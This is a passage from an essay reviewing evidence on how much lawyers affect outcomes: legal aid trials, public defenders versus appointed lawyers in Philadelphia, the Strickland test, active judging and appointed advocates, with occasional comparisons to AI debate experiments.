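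The oldest of the three trials took place in New York City's housing court. Carroll Seron and colleagues published it in 2001, and Greiner and Pattanayak summarise it. The researchers approached tenants who were behind on their rent as they queued outside the court clerk's office, and used a lottery to decide whom to offer a lawyer. Tenants offered a lawyer missed fewer hearings, had fewer judgments and eviction warrants against them, and obtained more orders for repairs and rent reductions. Their cases took about a month longer, though the number of motions and court appearances did not rise detectably. Only 56% of the tenants offered a lawyer ended up with one, partly because the organisers at first tried to select cases. The effect of actually having a lawyer was therefore probably larger than the difference between the two groups.

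Greiner and Pattanayak trust one other American experiment, a pair of trials that Vaughan Stapleton and Lee Teitelbaum published in 1972. The trials offered lawyers to some children in juvenile delinquency cases, which American law treats as civil, in two cities they called Gotham and Zenith. The offers had no visible effect in Gotham. In Zenith, 40% of the children offered a lawyer were found delinquent, compared with 56% of those who were not offered one.

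| Trial | Share with full representation (offer / no offer) | Help for people without an offer | Result (offer / no offer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston unemployment appeals | over 90% / about 39% | Phone numbers of other services | Won: 76% / 72% |
| Massachusetts District Court | 93% / 4% | Class and help with forms | Kept home: 66% / 38% |
| Massachusetts Housing Court | 82% / 8% | Class or meeting, then a lawyer for the day | Kept home: 33% / 34% |
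| New York housing court | 56% / 4% | No lawyer from the trial | Fewer judgments and warrants with an offer |
| Zenith juvenile court | 82% / 39% | No lawyer from the trial | Found delinquent: 40% / 56% |
| Gotham juvenile court | 83% / 11% | No lawyer from the trial | No visible difference |

People found a lawyer elsewhere more often in Zenith, where the trial still showed an effect, than in Gotham, where the trial showed none. That is a reason not to attribute every null result to people finding lawyers elsewhere.

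### Why one eviction trial found an effect and the other did not

The Housing Court trial compared full representation with more limited help from a lawyer for the day, so it can't show that lawyers are useless there. The optimistic interpretation is that the lawyer for the day did as much good as full representation at a fraction of the cost. Greiner and colleagues take this seriously but do not entirely believe it, and some of the results give reason for doubt. Only a little over half of the people who could have used the lawyer for the day did. As a group, the people in the Housing Court who were not offered full representation did no better than the people in the District Court who had only been to a class (34% kept their homes, against 38%). The Housing Court tenants with full representation did no better than those District Court tenants either.

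This compares people across two trials, and they were not randomly assigned to a court. Greiner and colleagues say they are speculating at this point. The tenants may have had different kinds of cases. In the District Court project, the legal aid office wrote to people whose landlords had sued them, and enrolled only those it thought would lose without a lawyer and win with one. In the Housing Court project, the office waited for people to call and did little screening, so it may have ended up with a mix of people who could cope alone and people no lawyer could help.

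Greiner and colleagues answer that such a mixture should still contain some cases that a lawyer could change, so if selection explained everything, the two groups' results should have differed somewhat. Instead they were almost identical. But the trial was small. Suppose a quarter of the tenants had the kind of case the District Court project selected, and full representation raised those tenants' chance of keeping their homes by the same 28 points but made no difference for the rest. The average gain over the whole group would be 7 points, which a trial of 184 people could easily fail to detect.

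The Housing Court's own procedures may also help explain the result. Almost no dispute went before the judge until the two sides had met with a Housing Specialist, who worked for the court. These specialists went well beyond ordinary mediation by explaining the law, investigating the facts, suggesting terms and predicting how the judge would rule. If the parties still didn't agree, the judge pressed them to settle. Of the 137 cases that went to court, only seven had a hearing with evidence. J-PAL also lists this forceful mediation among the likely reasons for the result, since it may have left the lawyers with little to influence.

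It is unclear whether that was good for the tenants. The specialists may have protected people without lawyers, or they may have steered everyone, with or without a lawyer, towards the same poor bargain. About two-thirds of the participants lost their homes, although around 70% had said at the start that they wanted to stay. Greiner and colleagues wonder whether a court should be running such forceful sessions.

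The lawyers in the two trials also behaved differently. *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides on the trials by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, describes the style of the Housing Court lawyers as "facilitative, deal-brokering". In cases with an offer of full representation, tenants there filed an average of 0.18 motions before judgment and demanded a jury 18% of the time, compared with 1.4 motions and 81% in the District Court. Jury trials are harder to schedule, so demanding one puts pressure on a landlord who wants the home back quickly. The Housing Court lawyers may have chosen badly, or may have been adapting to a court where the same judge heard every case and nearly all of them settled. With only two trials, we can't separate the effect of the lawyers' style from the effect of the court.

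The landlords' own lawyers might also have mattered. About 90% of landlords in the District Court had one, so a tenant who wasn't offered full representation usually faced a lawyer alone. In the Housing Court, only around 60% of landlords had one, so full representation must have put quite a few tenants in a stronger position than their landlords, but it produced no gain that the trial could detect.

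### Knowing the law and getting a court to apply it

A common suggestion is that lawyers matter more where the procedure is complicated, and Rebecca Sandefur's *The Impact of Counsel* (2010), a synthesis of earlier studies, reached that conclusion. It fits the contrast between the unemployment hearing, with its single yes-or-no question, and the District Court, with its requests for evidence, counterclaims and juries. Greiner and Pattanayak doubt this kind of synthesis. They object that the studies behind a related manuscript by Sandefur covered only cases that reached a hearing, and that pooling them leaves a very wide range of possible effects.

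Both courts in the eviction trials applied the same Massachusetts law, so complexity alone does not explain the results. The courts differed in how much of the formal procedure the parties used.

In the District Court trial, tenants who weren't offered a lawyer demanded a jury in 74% of cases, nearly as often as tenants who were. The class had evidently taught them that they could, yet far fewer of them kept their homes. Greiner and colleagues suggest that a landlord takes the threat of a jury trial more seriously when it comes from someone able to conduct one. Tenants who were offered a lawyer also filed more motions, 1.4 per case against 0.81. The trial doesn't isolate the cause, because the lawyers surely knew more housing law as well and may have spotted defences that the class did not cover. But it does suggest that teaching tenants their rights helps them much less than offering them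 a lawyer who can use those rights.

In Gotham, by contrast, the lawyers knew the children's rights to stay silent, question witnesses and keep out second-hand evidence. But the procedure was informal and centred on the judge, who could discourage the lawyers from insisting on these rights. Stapleton and Teitelbaum thought this was why the lawyers made so little difference. If they were right, a skilled advocate needs a judge who will respond to a good objection. The same may be true of the Housing Court, where lawyers had hardly any occasion to object.

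### Objections to the null results

Many legal aid lawyers were hostile to the Boston trial. Selbin, Charn and colleagues (2012), who had spent most of their careers in legal aid, collected the complaints in *Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice*. One was that the trial had tested offers from students, when the interesting question is what experienced lawyers achieve. Greiner and Pattanayak reply that the Bureau's students were carefully selected and well supervised, and that an administrative judge told them, "The Harvard kids know their cases." Few specialists take such appeals because the fees are low, so the students were probably among the best help a claimant could expect. They make a similar reply about the Housing Court lawyers, arguing that if the state gave every tenant a lawyer, most of those lawyers would not be veterans of housing law.

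Another objection is that too many people without an offer found a representative anyway. Greiner and Pattanayak point out that the groups still differed enough in representation for the trial to detect the delay. But the delay was large and consistent, and the trial could have missed a moderate effect on winning, as their own range for the effect of representation shows.

Some lawyers disliked the lottery because it stopped them from using their judgement about whom to help. One told the researchers, "We can see the blood now," meaning that the office could no longer turn people away without learning about them first. Greiner and Pattanayak doubt that lawyers can tell from a short interview which cases their help will change, and they propose using two lotteries to test whether they can. The first would decide whether lawyers or chance would choose the clients, and the second would choose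 the clients in the cases left to chance. If lawyers are good at choosing, results across the whole group should be better when they choose than when chance does. An office can also screen applicants before a lottery, as the District Court project showed.

The result did not much trouble Selbin and colleagues. They thought unemployment hearings were about as easy as legal proceedings get, and that the claimants, who had recently held jobs, were probably better able than most legal aid clients to speak for themselves. They also suggested that the hearings may be easy because of lawyers. Experienced advocates in Boston had brought many such cases over the decades and pressed the agency to treat claimants fairly. If they all left, the hearings might get worse for everyone. A trial that varies only whether each claimant is offered a lawyer can't detect this effect. One of the 78 claimants offered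 a lawyer brought a case that led the agency to change its rules for people who lose seasonal part-time jobs, but the trial counted it as a single case.

The trials give only limited evidence on whether the right side won. About 35 of the unemployment decisions went to a further appeal. Of the 32 or so appeals that had been decided when Greiner and Pattanayak wrote, all but one upheld the administrative judge, but most claimants never appealed. For lack of a better measure, Greiner and Pattanayak suggest using the result that competent lawyers on both sides would produce as a stand-in for the correct one. The District Court tenants who were offered a lawyer came close to that situation, because nearly all of them and most of their landlords had lawyers. By this standard, many of the tenants who went on alone lost homes that they should have kept. But a landlord may also have settled because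 a jury trial was slow and expensive, even when the tenant had no good defence.

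## Better and worse defence lawyers in Philadelphia murder cases

Unlike most tenants facing eviction, poor people charged with murder get a free lawyer. In Philadelphia, about 95% of murder defendants cannot afford to hire their own. From April 1993, how good a lawyer they got depended largely on their place in a clerk's log book.

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) studied 3,157 people charged with murder in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005, using the way lawyers were assigned as a natural experiment. Defendants were listed in a book, and every fifth one went to the Defender Association of Philadelphia, a non-profit whose public defenders earn a salary. Judges took turns appointing private lawyers for the other four, and the county paid their fees.

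### How the log book worked as a lottery

Using the log book, the clerk assigned 480 of these defendants to the Defender Association and 2,677 to appointed lawyers. The Association's share was below a fifth because the clerk sometimes skipped its turn, as it could not represent two defendants in the same case or anyone whose defence might conflict with its duties to a former client. Otherwise the process was mechanical. Anderson and Heaton compared the two groups on 29 characteristics, including age, neighbourhood, criminal record and current charges. The Association's group had more people with earlier theft charges (44% against 38.5%) and fewer facing a weapons charge (77% against 83%), but overall the differences were no larger than chance could explain.

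Many defendants then changed lawyers. Only 59% of those whom the clerk sent to the Association still had a public defender at their formal arraignment, the hearing on the charges. By then 15.5% of the others had one too, many because the Association took them on to replace clients it had lost. As in the eviction trials, the difference between the groups therefore understates the effect of the lawyer. Assignment by the log book changed the type of lawyer for about 44 defendants in every 100, so a gap of 6.7 percentage points in life sentences implies an effect of about 15 points (6.7 ÷ 0.44). The estimates in the last column below also adjust for the defendants' backgrounds and charges.

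| Outcome | Sent to an appointed lawyer | Sent to a public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −4 points (could be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty to at least one charge | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21 points |

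In relative terms, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. Anderson and Heaton calculated expected time from national records of how long prisoners of a similar age with similar sentences had served.

I would not put equal weight on all of these.

The life-sentence result is the most reliable. It appears with or without the adjustments, and also among co-defendants in the same case, who faced the same witnesses and the same police work. But the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 25 points. The murder result is less reliable. Without the adjustments it shrinks to 5 points, which could be due to chance, and it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Death sentences were too rare to compare.

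Simply comparing public defenders' clients with other defendants would have missed much of this. When Anderson and Heaton did that with the same data, the estimated effect on life sentences fell to about 5 points and the estimated effect on murder convictions disappeared.

Since the two groups were alike at the start, differences in guilt cannot easily explain the gap in life sentences. But the study does not show which sentences were right, because a plea to a lesser charge may spare someone an undeserved murder conviction or let a murderer off lightly.

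### Pay, time and teamwork

To find out why the results differed, Anderson and Heaton interviewed three judges, four current or recent public defenders and thirteen lawyers who took appointments. The interviews are softer evidence than the log book, and Anderson had worked for eight years in another unit of the Defender Association. But many of the differences the interviewees described were built into the rules.

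An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial. In comparable federal cases, where the death penalty was possible but prosecutors did not seek it, the median lawyer spent 436 hours preparing. For that many hours, $2,000 comes to less than $5 an hour. Lawyers earned nothing for extra preparation but $400 for each full day in court, so five days of trial paid as much as all the preparation. There was no limit on how many cases a lawyer could accept.

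Appointed lawyers also needed a judge's permission and money to hire an expert or investigator, and judges sometimes refused. The same judges controlled future appointments and had crowded schedules, which gave lawyers some reason not to ask for much. One appointed lawyer denied that this affected anyone's work.

The Association put two lawyers on every murder case from the start, with investigators and with specialists who researched the client's life for evidence that might reduce the sentence. It had its own budget for experts, and a mental health expert routinely examined every client. Most appointed lawyers worked alone. One of them described "defense lawyer syndrome", in which a lawyer comes to believe that the defence is stronger than it is. A colleague who knows the case can correct that mistake before the client turns down a good plea offer.

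### Argument or evidence

Little of this concerns skill in argument. Some interviewees thought the appointed lawyers were as good in the courtroom as the public defenders, or better, and the court required special qualifications for potential death-penalty cases. But even these interviewees conceded that the fees made it irrational to prepare thoroughly.

The guilty pleas also suggest that much of the difference arose before trial. Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty far more often, but about the same share of both groups were convicted of something. Anderson and Heaton interpret this as a sign that public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to a lesser charge and so avoid a life sentence. Persuading them took repeated visits to build trust. By contrast, one appointed lawyer thought time with the client was "highly overrated" and generally took a client's wish for a trial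 at face value.

The same figures imply that public defenders lost a smaller share of the cases they took to trial. They may have argued better, or been better at choosing which cases to try. The data cannot separate these explanations, or show how much of the effect came from missing evidence, bad advice or weak argument. The evidence that lawyers failed to investigate comes mostly from court rulings. Anderson and Heaton reviewed forty Philadelphia death-penalty cases in which courts had found an appointed lawyer's work inadequate, and failure to prepare was a recurring problem. In one, the lawyer had never met the client before trial and specifically remembered only one phone call, of less than half an hour.

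AI debate experiments often remove this kind of inequality. In Michael and colleagues' reading-comprehension debates, for example, both debaters can read the whole story, so neither needs money or permission to look for evidence, although a weaker debater can still overlook the decisive passage.

### Other places that assign lawyers by chance

Philadelphia paid appointed lawyers unusually low fees, so the gap between them and public defenders may be unusually large there. Anderson and Heaton compare their results with Radha Iyengar's 2007 study of federal courts, which pay appointed lawyers by the hour. Public defenders in those courts reduced expected sentences by 16%, about half the 31% reduction in average sentences in Philadelphia. In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov compared co-defendants in San Francisco and found that public defenders reduced the chance of prison by 22% and the length of prison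 sentences by 10%.

These studies compare two systems of providing lawyers, while *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) compared individual lawyers within one system, the public defender's office in Las Vegas. The office had begun assigning cases at random as part of reforms prompted by the case of Roberto Miranda, who had been sentenced to death after an inexperienced public defender represented him. The study covered 76 lawyers and 11,866 felony cases. Overall, 39% of defendants went to jail or prison, but the rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer near the top of the range (90th percentile) than for clients of one near the bottom (10th percentile).

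Some of that gap is probably luck. With an average of only about 156 cases each, 76 equally good lawyers would show a gap of about 10 points by chance. The actual spread was wider than chance would produce, so the lawyers differed, but the true gap may be nearer 10 points than 14. Ten more years in the office was associated with sentences about 17% shorter, but the rank of a lawyer's law school made no detectable difference.

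Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, did correct for this kind of luck. They studied 180 private lawyers whom a rotating list assigned to minor criminal cases around Austin, Texas. A charge was 6 percentage points more likely to be dismissed with a lawyer at the 90th percentile than with one at the 10th; the average dismissal rate was 53%. Here the better lawyers were slightly less experienced and less likely to have attended a top law school. Race, experience and schooling together explained only 8% of the variation between lawyers, so a court could not easily have identified the better ones from their CVs.

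Lawyers in the same office or on the same list have similar pay rules, so the fee system alone cannot explain why some do better than others. But pay still matters. Mikdash and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Landon in which dismissals became 5.5% less likely and jail 6.5% more likely after a statewide cut in lawyers' hourly pay.

### The Strickland test

A defendant who had a bad lawyer can ask a court to overturn the result. The test comes from *Strickland v. Washington*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984, and it still applies, according to the Jailhouse Lawyer's Manual's *Chapter 12 Ineffective Assistance of Counsel* (2025), a legal guide for prisoners. The defendant must prove two things:

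1. The lawyer's performance was deficient, meaning that it fell below an objective standard of reasonableness. The court must start from a strong presumption that it did not.
2. The poor performance caused prejudice, meaning a reasonable probability that the result would otherwise have been different. The probability must be high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome.

A court can reject a claim on the second point, prejudice, without deciding whether the lawyer performed badly. But courts presume prejudice when a lawyer entirely fails to test the prosecution's case.

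Washington had pleaded guilty in Florida to three murders, against his lawyer's advice. According to the opinion, as published by Justia, the lawyer prepared for the sentencing hearing by talking to Washington and telephoning his wife and mother, but he looked for no other character witnesses and did not request a psychiatric examination. He felt hopeless about the case. He also reasoned that if he offered no new evidence about Washington's character and state of mind, the prosecution could not cross-examine Washington or call its own psychiatrist. The judge imposed the death penalty. Washington later produced statements from 14 friends, neighbours and relatives who would have testified for him, along with two reports on his mental state. The Supreme Court held that the lawyer had acted reasonably and that the new evidence would not have changed the sentence.

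### Why the test catches few bad lawyers

The lawyer's reasoning in *Strickland* may have been sound, but the case shows how hard it is to tell a decision from an omission. A lawyer who investigates and then decides not to call a witness leaves much the same transcript as one who never looked for the witness. FindLaw's *Sixth Amendment Right to Effective Assistance of Counsel* explains that strategic choices made after a thorough investigation are almost impossible to challenge, and that a reasonable decision not to investigate gets the same protection.

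Prejudice is harder still to prove. The court has to work out how the trial would have gone with a better lawyer, mainly from the record of the trial the worse lawyer conducted. Justice Marshall objected in his dissent, which Anderson and Heaton quote, that the evidence of harm "may be missing from the record precisely because of the incompetence of defense counsel". He added that a transcript may not reveal how the prosecution's witnesses would have stood up to a shrewd, well-prepared cross-examiner. New evidence, which Washington tried to use, can fill some of the gaps, but somebody has to find it, and Barry Jones's case shows that a second bad lawyer can prevent a federal court from considering it. Jeremiah Sweeney, whose case the Supreme Court sent back in *Clark v. Sweeney*, also faced a state court's earlier finding that his lawyer's work was adequate.

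A transcript of an AI debate has the same defect, since it omits any rebuttal that the honest debater failed to think of. But an experimenter can run the debate again with a stronger debater to see whether the result changes, which a court cannot do with a murder trial.

In Philadelphia, much of the harm seems to have come from pleas that never happened, which leave even less of a record. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the right to an effective lawyer covers plea negotiations. In one of the two cases, *Missouri v. Frye*, a lawyer received a written offer of 90 days in jail and never told his client, who ended up with three years. The letter made that failure easy to prove. There would be no similar document to prove a lawyer's failure if he told his client about the offer but visited too rarely to win the client's trust, or sincerely believed the case was winnable.

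Anderson and Heaton's results would not help an individual prisoner much. Taken at face value, a 62% reduction means that most of the appointed lawyers' clients who received life sentences would have received something less with a public defender. Anderson and Heaton estimate the number at 396. But nobody can tell from the average which clients those were, and the test requires each prisoner to show what difference the lawyer made in their own case. The forty rulings Anderson and Heaton reviewed show that courts sometimes catch serious failures, at least when a death sentence is at stake.

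They would rather prevent the errors, as hospitals and airlines try to, than blame individual lawyers afterwards. Their tentative suggestions include checklists, larger teams with fewer lawyers and more non-lawyers, and more disclosure of the prosecution's evidence before trial. In many American courts, the defence first sees most of the prosecution's witnesses when they testify, so the defence depends heavily on how well one lawyer can cross-examine a stranger without notice.

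## What courts do when one side is weak or missing

Murder defendants in Philadelphia got better results when their lawyers had more time, money and colleagues. But many courts have no lawyers to offer, so they try to make up for a weak or missing advocate in other ways. The judge can do part of the advocate's work by questioning the parties, explaining the law and developing the record when a party cannot do it well. Reformers call this active judging. A court can also appoint someone to argue the undefended side, or require more proof from the side that turned up.

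### Turner v. Rogers and its substitutes for a lawyer

Michael Turner owed $51.73 a week in child support and was $5,728.76 behind when he came before a South Carolina family court in 2008. Neither he nor the child's mother, Rebecca Rogers, had a lawyer. A parent who cannot pay is not in contempt of court, so the case depended on whether Turner could pay. When the judge asked if he wanted to say anything, Turner apologised, talked about his drug use, and mentioned that he had broken his back and applied for disability benefits. The judge asked him nothing about money and sentenced him to twelve months in jail unless he paid in full. The order form had a line to record whether he was able to pay, and the judge left it blank.

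Turner appealed, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) rejected an automatic right to one, but held that his imprisonment was unlawful because he had received neither a lawyer nor an adequate substitute. The majority listed four safeguards that together could be enough:

1. Notice that ability to pay is a critical issue.
2. A form, or something similar, to collect information about the parent's finances.
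3. A chance at the hearing to respond to statements and questions about them.
4. An express finding by the judge that the parent can pay.

Turner had mentioned two facts in his favour, but nobody had told him they were the ones that mattered, and the judge did not follow them up. The form would have put his finances on record, and the judge would have had to consider them to make the finding.

The majority also worried about Rogers. A lawyer for Turner alone would have created an "asymmetry of representation", which might have delayed payments or led the court to deny a family money it was owed. The ruling therefore covers disputes between two people without lawyers, but not cases in which the parent owes the money to the state, which will probably have a lawyer.

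The federal government, which was not a party but had long experience of enforcing child support, proposed the safeguards. Turner had asked only for a lawyer. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the majority had decided the case on a ground neither party had raised, so the Court's best-known list of remedies for weak advocacy is an exception to the party-presentation principle.

The majority cited no study comparing results with and without the safeguards. Abel's *Evidence-Based Access to Justice* proposes that any substitute for a lawyer should lead to the same rate of wins and losses as full representation by a competent one. The class for tenants in the Massachusetts District Court trial clearly failed this demanding test. So did two kinds of partial help in Jessica Steinberg's study of California evictions, which Engler's *When Does Representation Matter?* (2013) summarises. Some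 tenants had help with their court papers, and others had a lawyer for a single settlement conference. These tenants were more likely than unassisted tenants to respond to the lawsuit and raise a recognised defence, but no more likely to keep their homes. The study did not assign help at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### Generous reading and the duty to develop both sides

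Judges can also help by reading a badly written document for what its author evidently meant. According to *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (Carpenter, Shanahan and colleagues, 2022), the usual American approach is to hold people without lawyers to the same standards as lawyers in principle, but to let judges interpret their filings generously, waive technical requirements or allow them to amend a defective claim. These measures add no evidence and don't help someone who has filed nothing.

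Some courts go further and supply the argument. In *Rhea v. Designmark*, an unemployment case, the highest court of the District of Columbia accepted that judges could consider a decisive argument never made by the worker, who had no lawyer. The court relied on the purpose of the unemployment law, which expects ordinary people to bring their own cases (Carpenter, 2018, *Active Judging and Access to Justice*). By contrast, Jeremiah Sweeney lost the new trial the Fourth Circuit had granted him because it was based on a claim he had not made.

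In Social Security disability hearings, normally no lawyer for the agency opposes the claim, so the judge has to do the work of both advocates. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four Supreme Court justices called these hearings inquisitorial and said that the judge has a duty to investigate the facts and develop the arguments for and against granting benefits. The Court held 5–4 that Juatassa Sims could raise issues in federal court that she had left out of her request to the agency's appeals body.

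Steinberg has proposed extending this model to ordinary civil courts. According to Carpenter and colleagues, who include Steinberg, the courts would provide forms, deliver documents, gather the facts, raise possible legal claims and draft the orders. By 2022 no court had adopted such a requirement. Such a duty also doesn't guarantee the result, because the same person looks for the arguments on both sides and then chooses between them, and a half-hearted search for one side's case may not show in the record.

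### British tribunals, twenty years apart

British tribunals decide disputes about matters such as benefits, jobs and immigration, usually with less formality than a court. In 1989 Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn published a study of four kinds of tribunal and found that representation still made a large difference. They estimated that a skilled representative raised the chance of success from 30% to 48% in social security appeals and from 20% to 38% in immigration hearings. People still needed to know the law and bring the right evidence, even when the hearing was informal.

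About two decades later, Michael Adler found a much smaller gap. Among people who had received advice before their hearing, those who represented themselves were only slightly less likely to win than those who had a representative. Adler argued that the gap was smaller because tribunals had become more active and now helped people to put their case.

That may well be right, but the two studies cannot establish it. Neither assigned representatives at random. They covered different mixes of tribunals, and both the law and the advice services changed between them. Advice before the hearing also helps in its own right. An adviser can tell someone which document to bring, or persuade someone with a hopeless case to drop it, which raises the success rate among the advised people who continue. Adler's finding is therefore better evidence for advice and an active tribunal together than for an active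 tribunal alone.

The Boston unemployment trial, where the judges also questioned witnesses first, had a much stronger design but was too small to settle the question.

In a 1993 article that Abel quotes, Hazel Genn doubted that it was enough to ask people whether they got a fair hearing, and asked whether fair procedures must also be related to just outcomes. Someone who never learns which fact would have won their case may still be quite satisfied with the hearing.

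### What judges do when they are free to help

Since 2010, the American Bar Association's model code of judicial ethics has stated that judges do not breach their duty of impartiality by making reasonable accommodations for people without lawyers. Most states have adopted similar wording. Slides published by NAPCO (2021), an organisation for court leaders, note that every state still leaves such help to the judge's discretion.

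The District of Columbia encourages judges to help people without lawyers more than most jurisdictions do. Carpenter and colleagues interviewed twelve D.C. judges who had heard unemployment appeals. All twelve said they adjusted procedures for people without lawyers. Ten routinely asked questions to bring out the facts, while the other two rarely did. Only four explained the substance of the law in detail.

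The judges disagreed about whether to explain the burden of proof. An employer who wants to stop a dismissed worker from receiving benefits has to prove misconduct, which requires intent. Some judges explained this to both sides at the start because they thought nobody should lose for not knowing what to prove. Others thought the explanation gave the employer a "roadmap". It helps the worker much less, since the worker wins if the employer fails to prove intent.

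Questions can have the same effect. Most of the judges would not question a worker until the employer had met its burden, because the worker's answers might supply the missing proof. To learn whether employers enforced a rule consistently, one judge asked them whether other employees had been in a similar situation and what had happened to those employees. The judge avoided asking about consistency directly, since employers would obviously say yes.

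An active judge can do damage by getting the law wrong. In *Berkley v. D.C. Transit*, another of the cases Carpenter describes, the employer did not appear, so the worker could have won without testifying. The judge told her, "if you choose to testify, you can meet your burden". She had no burden to meet, but she testified and lost the case because of her own evidence. The appeals court held that the judge's confusing and mistaken explanation had harmed her.

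These interviews record what the judges said they did. Carpenter and colleagues spent about 200 hours watching eleven judges conduct 357 protective order hearings in three other courts, which they gave invented names. Protective orders can bar a person from contacting someone they have abused or threatened. In every hearing, at least one side had no lawyer.

The researchers chose the three courts because they expected them to differ. Centerville was a national leader in reform, with regular training, ethics rules that encouraged judges to help, and case law that sometimes required them to ask questions. Townville had training and written guidance, but its ethics rules permitted help without encouraging it. Plainville had similar ethics rules but no training or statewide guidance.

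The judges in all three gave little help, used legal jargon and often refused to answer questions. One Centerville judge told the interviewers that people without lawyers are too embarrassed to ask what a word means, but in court the same judge mocked a jailed man for asking what "oppose" meant.

The judges asked many questions, but most were leading ones based on the petition, the form filled in by the person seeking protection. Local organisations helped many petitioners prepare it. Defendants had no equivalent form or comparable help, so judges had no written account from them to read generously. After taking the petitioner through the allegations, judges typically asked the defendant something like "Anything you want to tell me?" The judge in South Carolina had asked Turner almost exactly the same thing.

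In one Centerville hearing, two people had each petitioned for an order against the other. The judge listened to the woman's evidence for a few minutes, then let the man say only a few sentences about his petition. The judge dismissed both petitions, hers partly because of how she had behaved in court and his partly because he had not produced enough evidence.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest several reasons. The judges they interviewed were unsure what their role allowed, and some thought they were already bending the rules. "I bend it, and I shouldn't," one said. They also had to hear dozens of cases in a morning. Centerville's administrators sent them monthly statistics on how quickly they were clearing cases, but nobody gave them feedback on how well they helped people without lawyers. And relying on the petition was a quick way to get through a hearing, even though it contained only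 one side's account.

The study covers one type of case, and only four of the eleven judges gave interviews. The researchers also had no independent account of the facts, so they can't say how often the judges missed something important. Judges elsewhere may do more. Statz's *It Is Here We Are Loved* describes rural tribal and state judges who take an active role in places with few or no lawyers. Still, the contrast between what the Centerville judge said and did is a reason to be cautious about the District of Columbia interviews.

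In a 2014 study that Carpenter cites, Shannon Portillo reported that judges in the same District of Columbia tribunal became more passive when only one side had a representative. The study gives few details, but if this is common, judges help least when the two sides are most unequal.

### Whether an active judge takes sides

Judges who help one party can be accused of no longer being neutral. One judge in the District of Columbia asks workers dismissed for lateness whether public transport failed or a child was ill, but expects employers to come prepared because they usually have more resources. An employer might fairly complain that the judge is looking for a defence for the worker.

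The usual reply is that a judge can be impartial without being passive. Engler made this argument in 1999, according to Carpenter and colleagues, and other reformers have since called for an "active umpire". If the judge asks the question in open court, both sides can hear and answer it. The employer can produce records showing that the buses were running. Asking openly avoids the surprise in *Clark* and partly answers Judge Miller's worry about courts developing arguments unseen.

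Openness does not solve everything, because the judge still chooses what to ask. The protective-order judges also asked their questions openly, but took most of them from one side's form. A chance to answer also does not help someone who has no idea what a good answer would be. It would be fairer to look for the strongest point on each side and give the other side a specific chance to rebut it, but these judges lacked the time to do that.

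A judge who stays passive helps the side with the better advocate. In *Turner*, neither side had a lawyer, and the judge's silence still left the decisive question unanswered.

### An appointed advocate for the undefended side

A court can avoid the judge's conflict of roles by having someone else make the argument. When neither party will defend the ruling that the U.S. Supreme Court is reviewing, the justices often invite an outside lawyer to defend it, as they did in *Greenlaw*. This lawyer, called an amicus curiae (friend of the court), has no client but files a brief and argues at the hearing like any other advocate.

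In *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), the government declined to defend a law that allowed prosecutors to use some confessions even when the police had not given the usual warnings. The Court appointed Paul Cassell, a law professor, to defend it, and he lost seven to two. In *Terry v. United States* (2021), a man convicted of a crack cocaine offence wanted a shorter sentence. After a new administration took office, the government changed its position and agreed that he was eligible. The Court appointed Adam Mortara to argue that he was not, and all nine justices ruled that way, rejecting the position both parties had taken.

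We can't tell from these cases how much difference the appointed lawyers made, because the justices might have reached the same answers alone. The cases also involved questions of law, which a good lawyer can argue with little more than a library. Appointing a lawyer this way is close to AI debate with assigned sides. Unlike the outside groups in *Sineneng-Smith*, these appointed lawyers defend a ruling already before the court and do not bring a new claim.

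The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers secret government requests for surveillance in national security cases. Its problem is harder because the target can't be there to object. In 2015 Congress required the court to keep a panel of outside advocates and to appoint one when a request raises a new or significant question of law, unless the court finds an appointment inappropriate. An advocate can, for instance, argue for the privacy of the people affected.

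Most requests raise no new legal question, so an error of fact can easily go unnoticed. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court had approved all four without an outside advocate. An advocate might not have caught the errors, because some of the missing information was in the FBI's own files. An appointed advocate can make an argument, but would need access to the records and time to search them to find omitted evidence.

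### Proof before judgment against an absent defendant

When the defendant is absent, a court can let the other side win by default or make it prove its case. Under the federal rules, a claimant seeking a fixed sum can often get a default judgment from the court clerk by submitting a sworn statement of the amount. For other claims, the judge may ask for evidence but does not always have to.

The rules are stricter when the absent defendant is the United States. A court may not enter a default judgment against the federal government unless the claimant establishes the claim with satisfactory evidence. Foreign governments have the same protection. For an absent member of the armed forces, Congress requires the court to appoint a lawyer before entering judgment. Federal law gives neither protection to most people sued over a debt.

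Some states have tightened their rules for debt buyers. Since 2012, Maryland has required these companies to file documents showing that the debt exists and that they own it. This adds evidence to the record without making the judge argue for the defendant. The effect on accuracy is hard to measure, because if fewer companies win, the rule may be stopping false claims or true ones whose paperwork has gone missing.

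Unemployment hearings in the District of Columbia apply the idea most strictly. The law there decides in advance which side should suffer from a missing advocate. Carpenter explains that the employer has the burden of proof, so an employer who stays away loses automatically and the worker doesn't have to prove anything.

But a proof requirement covers only what the claimant has to prove. In the North Carolina case, even if the claimant had produced perfect records of the debt, nobody would have raised the absent debtor's defence that the claim was too old.

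## What a judge can infer from an advocate's silence: models and laboratory tests

When the North Carolina debtor failed to say that Unifund's claim was too old, the law treated the silence as giving up the defence. Judges also draw conclusions about facts from silence. They may reason that if a claim had a serious flaw, the other side would have pointed it out. This reasoning is less reliable when the other side was less likely to find the flaw.

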